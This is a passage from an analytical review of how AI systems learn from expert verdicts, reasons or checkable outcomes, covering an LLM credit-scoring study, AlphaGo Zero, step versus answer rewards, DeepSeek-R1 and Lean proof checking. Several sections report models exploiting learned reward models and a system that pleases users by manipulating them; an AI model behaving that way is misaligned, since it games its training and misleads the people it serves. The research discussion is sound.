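The two studies use different kinds of criterion. The good and bad labels in the credit data record whether the borrower complied with the credit contract, according to the documentation for a corrected version of the data, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019). The original German description, reprinted in Universität Hamburg's *Datei Kredit.sav, Variablenbeschreibung und Umkodierungen*, also refers to former borrowers, 30 percent of whom could not repay as agreed.

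The bank's policy, as Weller and Barkett call it, is therefore a model of repayment. In lens model terms, its weights estimate cue validities, so the cosine compares a language model with the facts, whereas in the court study it compares a language model with an expert. The two studies' results could differ because one targets outcomes and the other verdicts, even if both institutions had equally stable norms.

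The bank's actual decisions can't serve as a target, because the data include only people who received a loan. As *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes, the bank had already judged all of them creditworthy. This is an extreme case of the selective labels problem. Every recorded decision is a "yes", so no regression could identify which facts led the bank to refuse people.

Whoever assembled the sample deliberately included many more bad loans than the bank really had, so the 70 percent share of good risks is neither the bank's approval rate nor its repayment rate. In the third condition, Weller and Barkett told Grok that it had approved too few people compared with the "historical base rate" of 70 percent. Grok then classed 99.5 percent of applicants as good risks. Weller and Barkett reasonably treat this as a failure, since Grok had turned a statistic into a rule. But the bank had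 lent to all 1,000 of these people, so this result was also closer than any other to the bank's own decisions.

The data do contain a little expert judgment. Universität Hamburg's table explains that experienced loan officers set the points for each category of a cue, generally with more points for what they considered a better sign. The table also gives each category's share of good and bad borrowers, from which one can work out how often people with each score repaid:

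| Loan officers' score | Current account | Credit history | Most valuable asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not used | 38% | not used |
| 1 | 51% | 43% | 79% |
| 2 | 61% | 68% | 69% |
| 3 | 78% | 68% | 69% |
| 4 | 88% | 83% | 56% |

The officers ranked bank accounts and credit histories in the right order. They gave owners of houses and land the highest score for assets and people with no known assets the lowest, but in this sample the owners repaid least often. Copying the officers' scores would make an AI more accurate in its use of bank accounts and credit histories, but less accurate in its use of assets.

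The officers may still have been right about applicants in general. If the bank lent to some homeowners with otherwise weak applications because they owned a house, homeowners would look like worse risks among its borrowers than among everyone who applied. Without the rejected applications, a developer can't tell whether the officers were right.

### The wrong words for the right numbers

The data also have errors in their codebook, which matter more for language models than for regressions. In 2019, the statistician Ulrike Grömping reported that the codebook for the version most researchers use, which dates from 1994, describes many categories wrongly. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* summarizes her report, and the UCI Machine Learning Repository calls the errors severe. The loans themselves date from 1973 to 1975, although the May version of Weller and Barkett's paper places the decisions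 in the 1990s.

Comparing the German table with the common codebook, WU Vienna's *Description of the German credit dataset*, shows some of them. In the common codebook, category 4 of credit history means "critical account" or loans at other banks, but in the German table it means that the person repaid earlier loans at the bank without trouble. Category 4 of the current account means "no checking account" in the common codebook, but a balance of at least 200 marks, or a salary account, in the German table. Category 4 is the best category for both cues, yet the common codebook makes it sound like a bad or at least doubtful sign.

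A regression is unaffected, because it sees only category numbers and learns from the outcomes which ones go with repayment. Someone who reads the descriptions and applies common sense will be misled. From the German table, one can calculate how accurate some simple rules would be on equal numbers of good and bad borrowers:

| Rule | Accuracy with the correct descriptions | Accuracy with the common codebook |
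|---|---|---|
| Refuse anyone with late payments or a critical account | 56% | 41% |
| Refuse anyone whose current account is overdrawn, or who has none | 68% | 45% |
| Refuse anyone with no known property | 44% | 55% |
| Approve only people who own their home | 47% | 57% |

The faulty descriptions turn two useful rules into harmful ones. They also make two rules look sensible that would fail with the correct descriptions, because the common codebook describes tenants as owners and people without property as owners of real estate. So the errors don't always hurt a sensible reader, but they do the most damage to the bank account cue, the most useful of the four.

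Errors of this kind could explain how a capable language model scores at or below 50 percent. A model with no relevant knowledge should score close to 50 percent. GPT-5.4-nano was right in 44.2 percent of cases, and random guessing on 600 cases would score that low only about twice in a thousand tries. This suggests that the model is making systematic errors.

The errors might also explain why stating the weights didn't reliably help. With the faulty codebook, an accurate description of the regression's weights would present a critical account as a strong sign of a good borrower. Because this seems absurd, a language model might ignore it or respond as if the prompt had said the opposite.

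We can't tell whether this happened, because Weller and Barkett cite the 1994 version but don't print their prompts. Even if they corrected the descriptions, the models would still have had to infer that homeowners in this sample repaid less often than tenants, which doesn't follow from common sense.

Earlier results on the same data are consistent with a problem in the data. In *Empowering Many, Biasing a Few* (2023), ChatGPT was right 44 percent of the time and GPT-4 54.5 percent, compared with 80.4 percent for the best specialized system. Language models improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, but the models in Weller and Barkett's study still scored between 44 and 54 percent. The two studies used different prompts and probably different mixes of good and bad borrowers, so the similarity may be partly a coincidence.

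In *Exploring the Reliability of Self-explanation and its Relationship with Classification* (2025), Yuan, Zhang and Ma of American Express tried to make the data easier for language models. They removed features that no longer made sense and replaced amounts in marks with an indication of whether the value was high or low. All three of the small models they tested then made less costly mistakes, and one became substantially more accurate. A language model's measured skill at judging credit therefore depends partly on how the files are written.

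A developer could easily test this directly by giving the same models the same 600 borrowers twice, once with the common descriptions and once with the corrected ones. If accuracy rose well above 50 percent with the corrected descriptions, there would be no need for contested norms to explain the models' poor results.

### Sex, age and foreign workers

Weller and Barkett worry that the bank's officers may have treated women, older people or foreign workers unfairly, and that an AI aligned with the bank would do the same. That worry is reasonable for a bank in the 1970s, but the data can't show whether it is true.

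According to the documentation, the data do not show a borrower's sex, because single men share a code with women who are married, divorced or separated. The common codebook describes that code as female. The German table still lists the two groups separately, and by its figures about 204 of the 310 people with this code were single men, so a regression weight for "women" would mostly describe men.

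The common version of the data reverses the foreign-worker cue, so that over 95 percent of the borrowers appear to be foreign workers, when the true figure is 37 out of 1,000. According to the German table, 33 of these 37 repaid, or 89 percent, compared with 69 percent of everyone else. With the labels reversed, foreign workers look like the worse risks and a regression will seem to show prejudice against them, although the same regression would slightly favor them if the labels were correct.

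The bank may still have been prejudiced. If its officers lent to foreign workers only when their applications were exceptionally strong, those who got loans would repay more often than other borrowers. A high repayment rate could therefore result from discrimination, though with 37 people it could also be chance.

A developer can still use the cosine method to audit a language model, as Weller and Barkett propose. The weights inferred from the model's decisions can show that it penalizes older applicants, whether or not the bank did. Weller and Barkett point out that two models with the same accuracy, and the same approval rates for different groups, could decide in very different ways. They also note that the European Union's AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk. This audit requires correct descriptions of the cues but no expert to compare the model with.

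### What the cosine leaves out

The cosine compares the weights of the cues and omits the intercept, so it doesn't show when one model approves far more people than another. Two models with identical weights have a cosine of exactly 1, even if their intercepts are −2.84 and 0.75. For an applicant whose good and bad signs cancel out, the first model would give a 5.5 percent chance of approval and the second a 68 percent chance.

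Weller and Barkett found that DeepSeek-v3.2 classed 5.5 percent of the 600 borrowers as good risks, while GPT-5.4-mini classed 68 percent as good risks. Their accuracies were similar, at 52.5 and 48.3 percent, so you can't see the difference in approval rates from accuracy either.

The difference would matter a great deal to a bank, which loses more from a bad loan than from turning away a good customer. The documentation for the common version, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)*, says that users should count approving a bad risk as five times as costly as refusing a good one. From the approval rates and accuracies, one can work out how many good and bad borrowers each model approved, and what its mistakes would cost on this scale:

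| Model | Approved | Good risks among them | Bad risks among them | Accuracy | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 33 | 24 | 9 | 52.5% | 321 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 38 | 17 | 53.5% | 347 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 225 | 109 | 116 | 48.8% | 771 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 303 | 134 | 169 | 44.2% | 1,011 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 408 | 199 | 209 | 48.3% | 1,146 |

GPT-5.4-mini's mistakes would cost more than three times as much as DeepSeek's. Refusing everyone would cost 300, less than using any of the five models, partly because half of these borrowers were bad risks. A real bank would see a far lower share, so the table is a poor guide to which model a bank should use. But it shows why a developer who compares weights should also compare approval rates.

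The cosine also does not depend on the overall size of the weights. If a model responds to every cue a tenth as strongly as the court does, the cosine between them is 1, although the model's decisions may look almost random.

### Stated and actual weights

Asking a language model for its reasons would be easier than fitting a regression to hundreds of its decisions, but the stated reasons may not be the real ones. Weller and Barkett leave it to future work to compare the cues models mention with the weights their decisions imply.

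Weller and Barkett compared the importance that models gave to protected attributes with the repayment regression. Claude Haiku treated foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8 percent of cases, though it has a low weight in the regression. The model did not mention age in 34.5 percent of cases and did not mention "personal status and sex" in 36.8 percent, though both have a medium weight. They suggest that models have learned that such attributes shouldn't affect a credit decision.

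That may explain the silence about age and sex, but not the emphasis on foreign workers. If the prompts used the faulty codes, nearly every file would have described the applicant as a foreign worker. Claude Haiku could then have mentioned this repeatedly, but a detail that is the same in nearly every file can't explain many of the differences between decisions.

Li, Xu and Li (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*, tested whether language models' stated reasons match their actual ones. They gave nine models decisions from 15 datasets on health, finance and public policy, asked each model which factors mattered most, and measured how much its predictions depended on each factor. The stated factors often differed from the measured ones, even for models that predicted well, and only a few models were both accurate and faithful to their stated reasons.

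Yuan and colleagues report that factual and logical errors in a model's explanations were both strongly related to whether its decision was right. They checked 100 explanations from each of their three small models on the German credit data. Depending on the model and the type of borrower, 16 to 32 percent contained a factual error, and 52 to 82 percent contained faulty logic, such as citing a bad sign as a reason for approval.

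Their statistics don't support this. They ran each test on 50 cases and report values as high as 96, but a standard test of whether two yes-or-no facts are related can't give a value above 50 with 50 cases. The reported probabilities match a different test, which asks whether the four combinations of right or wrong decision and sound or faulty explanation are equally common. That test can give a high value just because most explanations contain no factual errors. For one group of borrowers, the figures imply that the model Llama-3.2-3B made the right decision about half the time whether or not its explanation contained a factual error.

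## Go and mathematics: answers that can be checked

Yuan and colleagues' tests could not show whether faulty reasoning made a model's loan decisions worse. Go and mathematics allow a better test because success can be measured with almost no noise. The rules of Go determine who won, and anyone can compare a numerical answer with the correct one. Developers can also produce new outcomes at any time by having a program play another game or try another problem. This has let them train similar systems with and without human reasoning and see which does better.

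### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned the game. Its developers first trained a neural network on a verdict target, the moves that human experts had made. They then improved this network by having it play against itself, and trained a second network to predict the winner from a position. During a game, AlphaGo looked ahead along the moves that the first network rated as likely and used the second to evaluate the resulting positions. One version beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

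AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. It has a single network that takes in the board and gives two outputs: p, a probability for each possible move, and v, a forecast of the winner between −1 and 1. The network started with random settings, so its first games were random too. In each position, the program ran 1,600 short simulations of how play might continue, and recorded how often it explored each move. These shares, π, usually favor stronger moves than p does, because they benefit from looking ahead. The program chose its moves from π until the game ended and the rules gave the winner, z, as 1 or −1. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

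loss = (z − v)² − π·log p

together with a small penalty on large weights. The first term shrinks as the forecast gets closer to the actual winner, and the second as the network's move probabilities get closer to the search's. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network a better target in turn.

The result of one game gives little information about which of its many moves were good, which is also why people learn slowly from outcomes. AlphaGo Zero addressed this by using its own search to produce a training target for every move. It also played 4.9 million games in three days.

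To find out what human games would have contributed, Silver and colleagues trained another network of the same design with the same formula. This time they replaced π with the move a human had played, and z with the winner of that human game. They tested both kinds of network on professional games:

| Network | Professional moves predicted correctly | Error in predicting who won |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
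| Trained on self-play for 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Larger network, trained on self-play for 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The network trained on human games was better at predicting human moves, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours of training. A developer who chose between them by how often they matched professionals' moves would have picked the weaker player.

The last column measures squared error, and a forecaster who gave both players even odds in every game would score 0.25. By these figures, the self-play networks were also better at predicting who would win games between humans, although the paper's main text states the opposite. The comparison is not quite fair, because Silver and colleagues gave predicting the winner only a hundredth of its usual weight when they trained on human games, to prevent overfitting. The human games also came from amateurs, so a network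 trained on professional games might have played better.

AlphaGo Zero still chose the same moves as professionals about half the time, and the stronger of its two networks matched them more often than the weaker one. It rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored variations that nobody had known. In the lens model's terms, its departures from the experts moved it toward the criterion. It also learned in a different order from people. Human beginners soon learn about "ladders", a way of chasing stones across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training. Grading it on how well it followed the human curriculum would have lowered its score while it was overtaking the experts.

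A program that starts from human games can still surpass human players. AlphaGo Master learned from human games and then from self-play, and it won 60 online games against top professionals and lost none. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11, but Master also used hand-designed features, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of the human games.

In Go, a program can try any legal move and see what follows, so researchers don't face the missing outcomes that make bail decisions so hard to study. But few professional tasks can be simulated perfectly.

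### Rewarding answers or steps

A language model can write out a solution to a mathematics problem, and its answer can then be checked. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives this example: Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? One model correctly worked out that he uses 6 a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and gave the right answer, 12.

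With *answer rewards*, this solution earns full credit. In Uesato and colleagues' version, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. A program compared each final number with the correct one, and nobody checked the steps. The researchers then trained the model further on the solutions that matched, and repeated the process for up to five rounds.

With *step rewards*, people read a sample of the model's solutions and mark the first major mistake in each. Every step before the mistake is labeled correct, and the step with the mistake and all later steps are labeled incorrect. A second model, the process reward model, learns to predict these labels. The main model then generates 96 versions of its next step, keeps the one the reward model scores highest, and repeats this until it reaches an answer. The researchers then train the main model on the solutions built this way.

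Uesato and colleagues tested two other methods. One trained the model to imitate solutions people had written. The other used an outcome reward model, which scores each step but is trained only on whether the final answer was right.

They ran these methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with 7,118 for training and 1,319 for testing. For the step labels, people annotated 1,560 solutions. To measure faulty reasoning, people checked 200 solutions with correct answers from each system and looked for any wrong step. At test time, each system wrote 96 solutions and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model. These are some of the results:

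| Training | How it chose a solution | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer rewards | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answer rewards | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
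| Imitation, then rewards from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then step rewards | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Learning from people's full written solutions, rather than from the final number alone, improved the answers only slightly but improved the reasoning more. The share of right answers with faulty reasoning fell from 19.8 to 11.4 percent, or from 12.4 to 4.4 percent when a reward model chose the solution. These percentages are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8 percent would be 7.9 if a fault counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7 if one rater was enough.

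Models trained only on final answers could still learn to check steps. The outcome reward model's scores agreed with human step labels 85 percent of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier than working out the answer internally. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other settings a bad method can succeed, as when a system trained to please its users does so by manipulating them.

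Sound reasoning also had a practical benefit. When the system that combined imitation with a process reward model could skip the 30 percent of problems on which its score was lowest, its error rate fell from 14.1 to 2.7 percent, about a fivefold reduction, compared with about threefold for the model trained on answer rewards.

Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clearer advantage for step feedback on harder problems. Working at OpenAI with MATH, a set of competition problems, they collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps, compared with fewer than 10,000 in the earlier study. They used the labels to train a reward model that picked the best of many solutions to each test problem, not to train the model that wrote the solutions. This reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of problems, compared with 72.4 percent for one trained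 on final answers.

The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the feedback type from the effect of the data. Step feedback also worked better in a smaller experiment, where Lightman and colleagues used their large reward model in place of the human labelers to give both kinds of feedback on the same solutions.

Neither study's step labels measured whether the AI reasoned like an expert. Uesato and colleagues asked labelers to mark a step if it stated something incorrect, or if the model would have to undo it to reach the solution. Labelers following these instructions would accept a strange but valid step and mark a familiar one that contained an arithmetic slip. Only the training on human-written solutions rewarded the AI for reasoning like a person, and it barely improved the answers.

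### Step labels without people

Human labels are expensive, so researchers often estimate them. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes having a model complete a partial solution many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. If 12 of 16 completions succeed, the partial solution's last step gets a score of 0.75.

This feedback scores each step using only information from final answers. The claim that there are two days in a day would get a high score, because a model that writes it will usually then multiply by 2 and reach the correct answer, 12. A correct step can also score badly if the model is too weak to finish the problem from there. These labels help a model find routes to the right answer, but they are a poor substitute for someone who checks whether each step is true.

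According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), reward models trained on solution steps also typically fail to generalize to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than language models that critique a solution step by step.

### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that answer rewards alone could produce a strong mathematical reasoner. The paper's first model, R1-Zero, received one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. A program checked the final answers to mathematics problems and ran tests on code.

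R1-Zero wrote 16 solutions to each question, and the training compared each one with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the wording of the right solutions more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. On the 2024 AIME, an American high school competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, well above the average for human competitors. Its solutions also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although the training included no examples of this.

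DeepSeek says it avoided human-written reasoning because people's solutions often leave out the checking and reconsidering that a model needs to learn, and because copying human patterns might keep the model from finding better ones. It says it avoided learned reward models because a model in long training tends to learn to get high scores from them without solving the problem, and because retraining them is complicated and takes a lot of resources. These objections to learned reward models apply equally whether the models grade answers or steps. They are reasons to use mechanical checks instead, and they would not apply to a mechanical check of each step.

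The paper's results only partly test the idea that human reasoning holds a model back. R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek also trained a model on thousands of readable examples written in a more human, conversational style. After that stage alone, the model scored 59.0 percent on the AIME. It reached 74.0 percent after training with rewards for correct answers, and the finished DeepSeek-R1, after several other kinds of training, reached 79.8 percent. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the finished model scored 71.5 percent and R1-Zero scored 75.8 percent. Starting with humanlike examples therefore made the reasoning easier to read but had no clear effect on final accuracy. Rewarding the model for sticking to one language did slightly lower its accuracy.

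Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from nothing, R1-Zero started from a base model that had already learned from a huge collection of web pages and books, including a great deal of mathematics and code. *DeepSeek-R1* says this material enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, and training could then reward the correct ones. Without that human reasoning, the model might never have written a correct solution. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they earn the same reward for accuracy, and the model learns nothing from them about how to solve the question.

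For tasks such as writing, where no reliable check exists, DeepSeek used human-made examples and kept the reward training short. When training against a learned reward model ran longer, DeepSeek's model started to exploit that reward model.

### Whether steps are easier to learn from

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, step feedback reduces the data a learner needs by only a limited amount, even though it shows where a solution went wrong. In their setting, the learner has a fixed collection of past solutions, each with only a total score, which is the sum of unseen scores for the individual steps. The learner looks for the step scores that best reproduce the totals, as one could work out the prices on a menu from many restaurant bills. It can then use these estimates in any method designed for step feedback.

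The theorem limits how far these estimates can be wrong about the average total score of a new strategy:

error ≲ H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of scored solutions, |R| is the number of scoring rules the learner considers, and δ is the chance the guarantee fails. The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor." C measures coverage, which is how much more often the new strategy takes any given step than the past solutions did.

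The result is surprising because it needs coverage only of individual steps. Take a task with ten steps and two options at each, where earlier choices don't affect later ones. If the past solutions were made by choosing at random, half of them contain the right option at any given step, so C is 2 for a strategy that always chooses correctly. But only one in 1,024 gets all ten steps right, so coverage of whole solutions is 1,024. Researchers had thought that learning from totals depended on this larger number, which grows exponentially with the length of the task. Jia and colleagues show that C is enough. Length still matters, because keeping the same guarantee for a task with twice as many steps takes eight times as many solutions.

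They also prove a result about step scores estimated from completed solutions. A good score is the *advantage* of a step, meaning how much it changes the chance of success compared with what the model would do on average at that point. The chance of success alone can mislead, because a harmful step that lowers it from 80 to 60 percent on an easy problem still leaves it higher than a helpful step that raises it from 10 to 30 percent on a hard one.

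In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied learners that must gather their own data by trial and error. They found a method that learns efficiently from total scores when good coverage is possible. But they also constructed a two-step problem where the data needed grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the score, compared with only the square of that number when the learner gets feedback on each step. Answer rewards therefore work best when a model already succeeds some of the time, as R1-Zero's base model did.

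None of this theory shows that rewarding correct final answers produces sound reasoning. The theorems concern the total score, and if only the final answer counts toward it, a false step that still leads to the right answer doesn't lower the score. The theorems are therefore consistent with Uesato and colleagues' finding that models with similar accuracy can have very different rates of faulty reasoning.

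### Learned judges and mechanical checks

By 2026, researchers were paying more attention to how steps are judged. *VeriGate* (2026) acknowledges that process reward models help a model learn which steps deserve credit, but warns that a model trained directly on their scores can exploit their systematic errors, raising its score without improving its reasoning. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts process reward models with fixed rules that a program can apply to each step. For example, if a step is supposed to take a list of numbers and return a single number, the program rejects it when it returns anything else. Such a rule needs no human labels and doesn't rely on a learned judge whose errors the model could exploit, but it doesn't check whether the number was worth calculating.

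*PRO-Step* (2026) points out that most of this research still concerns subjects where logic decides whether a step is correct. When a model answers questions by searching documents, a judge must also decide whether each passage supports the claim drawn from it. The reward model in *PRO-Step* therefore checks both the logic and the evidence. The standard is still whether a step is correct and supported, and an expert's habits matter only if they help the model meet it.

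### Proof checkers

Answer rewards don't work when a problem asks for a proof, because the question already contains the conclusion and only the steps can be wrong. A proof checker solves this by verifying every step mechanically. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* gives a tiny example, a proof that if A is true, then B implies A:

1. Assume A.
2. Assume B as well.
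3. A is true, by line 1.
4. So B implies A, by lines 2 and 3.

Each line of a formal proof must be an assumption or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. In Lean, a widely used language for such proofs, a small program called the kernel applies the rules. The kernel would accept a proof with a hundred unnecessary lines if each one followed from earlier lines, but it would reject an elegant proof with one gap, even if every mathematician could fill the gap at a glance.

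The largest demonstration so far came on November 20, 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge works at Anthropic and found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person about 590 days to read at one line per second for eight hours a day.

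The Lean community certified the proof the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things that its members had established:

- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and produced the same raw proof file.
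- The code proves that statement and not a similar-looking one. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

Formal proofs show that two of the checkers can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. The community also ran the checks on an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere.

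A proof could still assume what it is supposed to show. To test for this, Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, listed the assumptions behind the proof's main theorems and found only the three standard ones used in ordinary Lean mathematics. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and one of the independent checkers processed the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

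A proof checker gives developers an outcome target that depends on every step being valid. The mask solution would fail because no rule allows a day to contain two days. The checker needs no examples of expert reasoning, and a confident style doesn't affect its result. It can also supply labels for other systems. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* mentions new work that trains step judges with formal verification tools instead of human annotators.

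Experts are still needed for the first item on the community's list, because the kernel would have accepted a valid proof of the wrong theorem if someone had defined the wrong function. The statement that Alpöge's proof had to match comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the statement's formalization more than a year earlier, so it is very unlikely that anyone shaped the statement to suit the proof.

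People may also want to understand a proof, which is a separate goal from knowing it is correct. When the Lean community declared full confidence in Alpöge's proof, it was still looking forward to work that would explain the new ideas. A developer who also wants an AI to produce explanations needs a training target besides correctness, and training on written reasoning has its own side effects.

Proof checking is spreading through research mathematics. Lean played a major role in both projects on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that became public in September 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). According to Lean's website, a project called Tau Ceti is building a library of formal mathematics. People set its direction with roadmaps, AI systems write and review the code, and Lean's kernel checks the proofs. Whether a proof passes does not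 depend on whether it resembles one that an expert would have written.

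## What to take from an expert: verdicts, reasons or neither

Few professions have an equivalent of the proof checker in mathematics. A developer who wants an AI to sort an investor's reading, for example, has no list of correct answers, but can ask investors which documents they would want to read and why. The investors' choices give the developer a verdict target, and their explanations give a process target in the form of written steps.

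### Investors' labels and instructions

Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, published in June 2026, describes an attempt to use both verdicts and reasons. Researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater chose six small tasks from investors' daily work. Three involve deciding whether a document is relevant, for example whether a central bank's statement signals where interest rates are going. The other three involve finding where the original analysis in a document or email ends and the boilerplate begins.

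Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT were right about 50 percent of the time when the prompt only stated the task. Bridgewater's experts then wrote detailed instructions and suggested better ways to frame some tasks. For example, they split "relevant" articles into interesting and uninteresting ones, because a small company's stock market debut is financial news but rarely matters to an investor who follows whole economies. The instructions and new framing raised accuracy to the mid-70s, and the best model reached 78.2 percent. Automatic methods for improving the prompts did not raise it further.

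The researchers also trained an open model, Qwen3-235B, on labeled examples. It reached 84.7 percent, with about 30 percent fewer mistakes than the best commercial model, and cost about a fourteenth as much to run. Their explanation is that a prompt can convey only what an expert can put into words, while a model trained on labels can learn the rest.

The comparison doesn't establish that explanation, though it is plausible. With a standard training method, the same open model reached 73.5 percent, less than the best commercial model reached with written instructions. The rest of the improvement came from changes to the training method, such as alternating between batches from the six tasks. A cleaner test would compare the same model given the instructions, the labels, or both.

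Label quality mattered too. The researchers first bought labels from non-experts, and models trained on them did poorly because the labels were often wrong. Having experts check every label would have been expensive, so the researchers trained a model on the non-experts' labels and had it relabel the same documents. Experts then checked only the documents where the model's label differed from the original.

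This is an efficient way to find careless mistakes, because a model fitted to many labels averages out such mistakes, much as a model of a judge removes the judge's inconsistency. It is less likely to find mistakes that the labelers make consistently. If they marked every stock market debut as interesting, the model would learn to do the same, and no expert would see those articles.

Accuracy in this study means agreement with Bridgewater's investors. That is a reasonable standard for a tool that chooses what they read, but nobody tested whether reading the chosen documents leads to better investment returns. Bridgewater built the model with Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines, so both companies have a commercial interest in the result.

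### New weights for the same observations

A developer can also keep what a judge notices and change only how much each observation counts. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *JudgeProfile* with language models that judge which of two AI responses is better. They asked 21 models for overall verdicts on 50,013 pairs of responses, and separately asked which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail.

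The judges often noticed the same things but drew different conclusions. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9 percent of attribute comparisons. For one pair of home workout plans, the judges split 8 to 11 on which was better, yet all 19 found the same plan more specific. But they agreed much less on some of the attributes that mattered most, such as factual accuracy (64 percent), so differences in how they weighted the attributes do not explain every disagreement.

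Cao and colleagues then fitted new weights to reference labels, leaving the attribute judgments unchanged. Average accuracy on new pairs rose from 66.48 to 71.97 percent, and all 21 judges improved. The gain was 4.0 percentage points without one dataset whose labels were unusually easy to predict from differences in style. Einhorn had also fitted weights to his pathologists' ratings, but he used them to predict survival. Most of the reference labels in Cao's study were human or AI preferences, so "accuracy" there mostly means agreement with another judge.

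The new weights did better than further training of the language model when labels were scarce. With 256 labels from each dataset, they did better on all four models tested. With all the training labels, about 2,200 per dataset, further training did better on three of the four. Reweighting has only 87 weights to estimate, but it can't correct a judge that misreads the responses. It is also slow because it takes 174 queries per pair of responses. Cao and colleagues asked about each attribute twice, once with the responses in each order.

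They also tried a prompt that named the six most important attributes and left the judge to apply them. On one model, Qwen3.5-4B, this raised accuracy but moved the judge's cue weights further from the target weights. A developer who graded that model by how closely its cue weights matched the target would have concluded that the prompt made it worse.

### Highlighted evidence

Experts can also show their reasons by marking the words that justify an answer. Researchers use the term *rationale* for these highlights and for any other explanation that accompanies a label. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) examined why training on rationales had often failed to improve accuracy. In one example, a model had to determine from a story about a birthday party whether Susan called five people. It answered incorrectly when given the full story but correctly when given only the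 sentences a person had highlighted.

Rationales therefore contained useful information, but training on them in the standard way did not reliably improve accuracy. The standard method teaches a model to pick out the highlighted words and answer from those alone. A model trained this way was less accurate than one trained only on answers on two sets of reading tasks (67.0 versus 68.1 percent, and 87.8 versus 89.7 percent), and more accurate on a third (90.7 versus 90.2 percent).

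Part of the problem is that missing words do more harm than extra ones. On the first set of tasks, highlights lost their advantage over the full text once about 40 percent of their words were removed, while adding irrelevant words did much less damage. Carton and colleagues therefore penalized omissions more heavily and, in their most accurate models, used the whole text with the important parts marked. The best versions reached 71.2, 90.1 and 91.5 percent accuracy, though the 0.4-point gain on the second set could easily be due to chance. Because these models could also ignore the highlights, the highlights are weaker evidence of why a model gave its answer.

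Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?*, compared two uses of experts' time: providing rationales and labeling more reports. The rationales were words that cancer registry specialists had highlighted in pathology reports as showing where a cancer began. A model trained on 87,252 reports identified the site correctly 88.5 percent of the time. Adding 96,679 highlights as extra training examples raised this to 88.8 percent, while adding the same number of new labeled reports raised it to 90.3 percent. A more advanced model scored 90.0 percent with the original reports alone, 90.4 percent with the highlights added and 90.8 percent with the new reports added.

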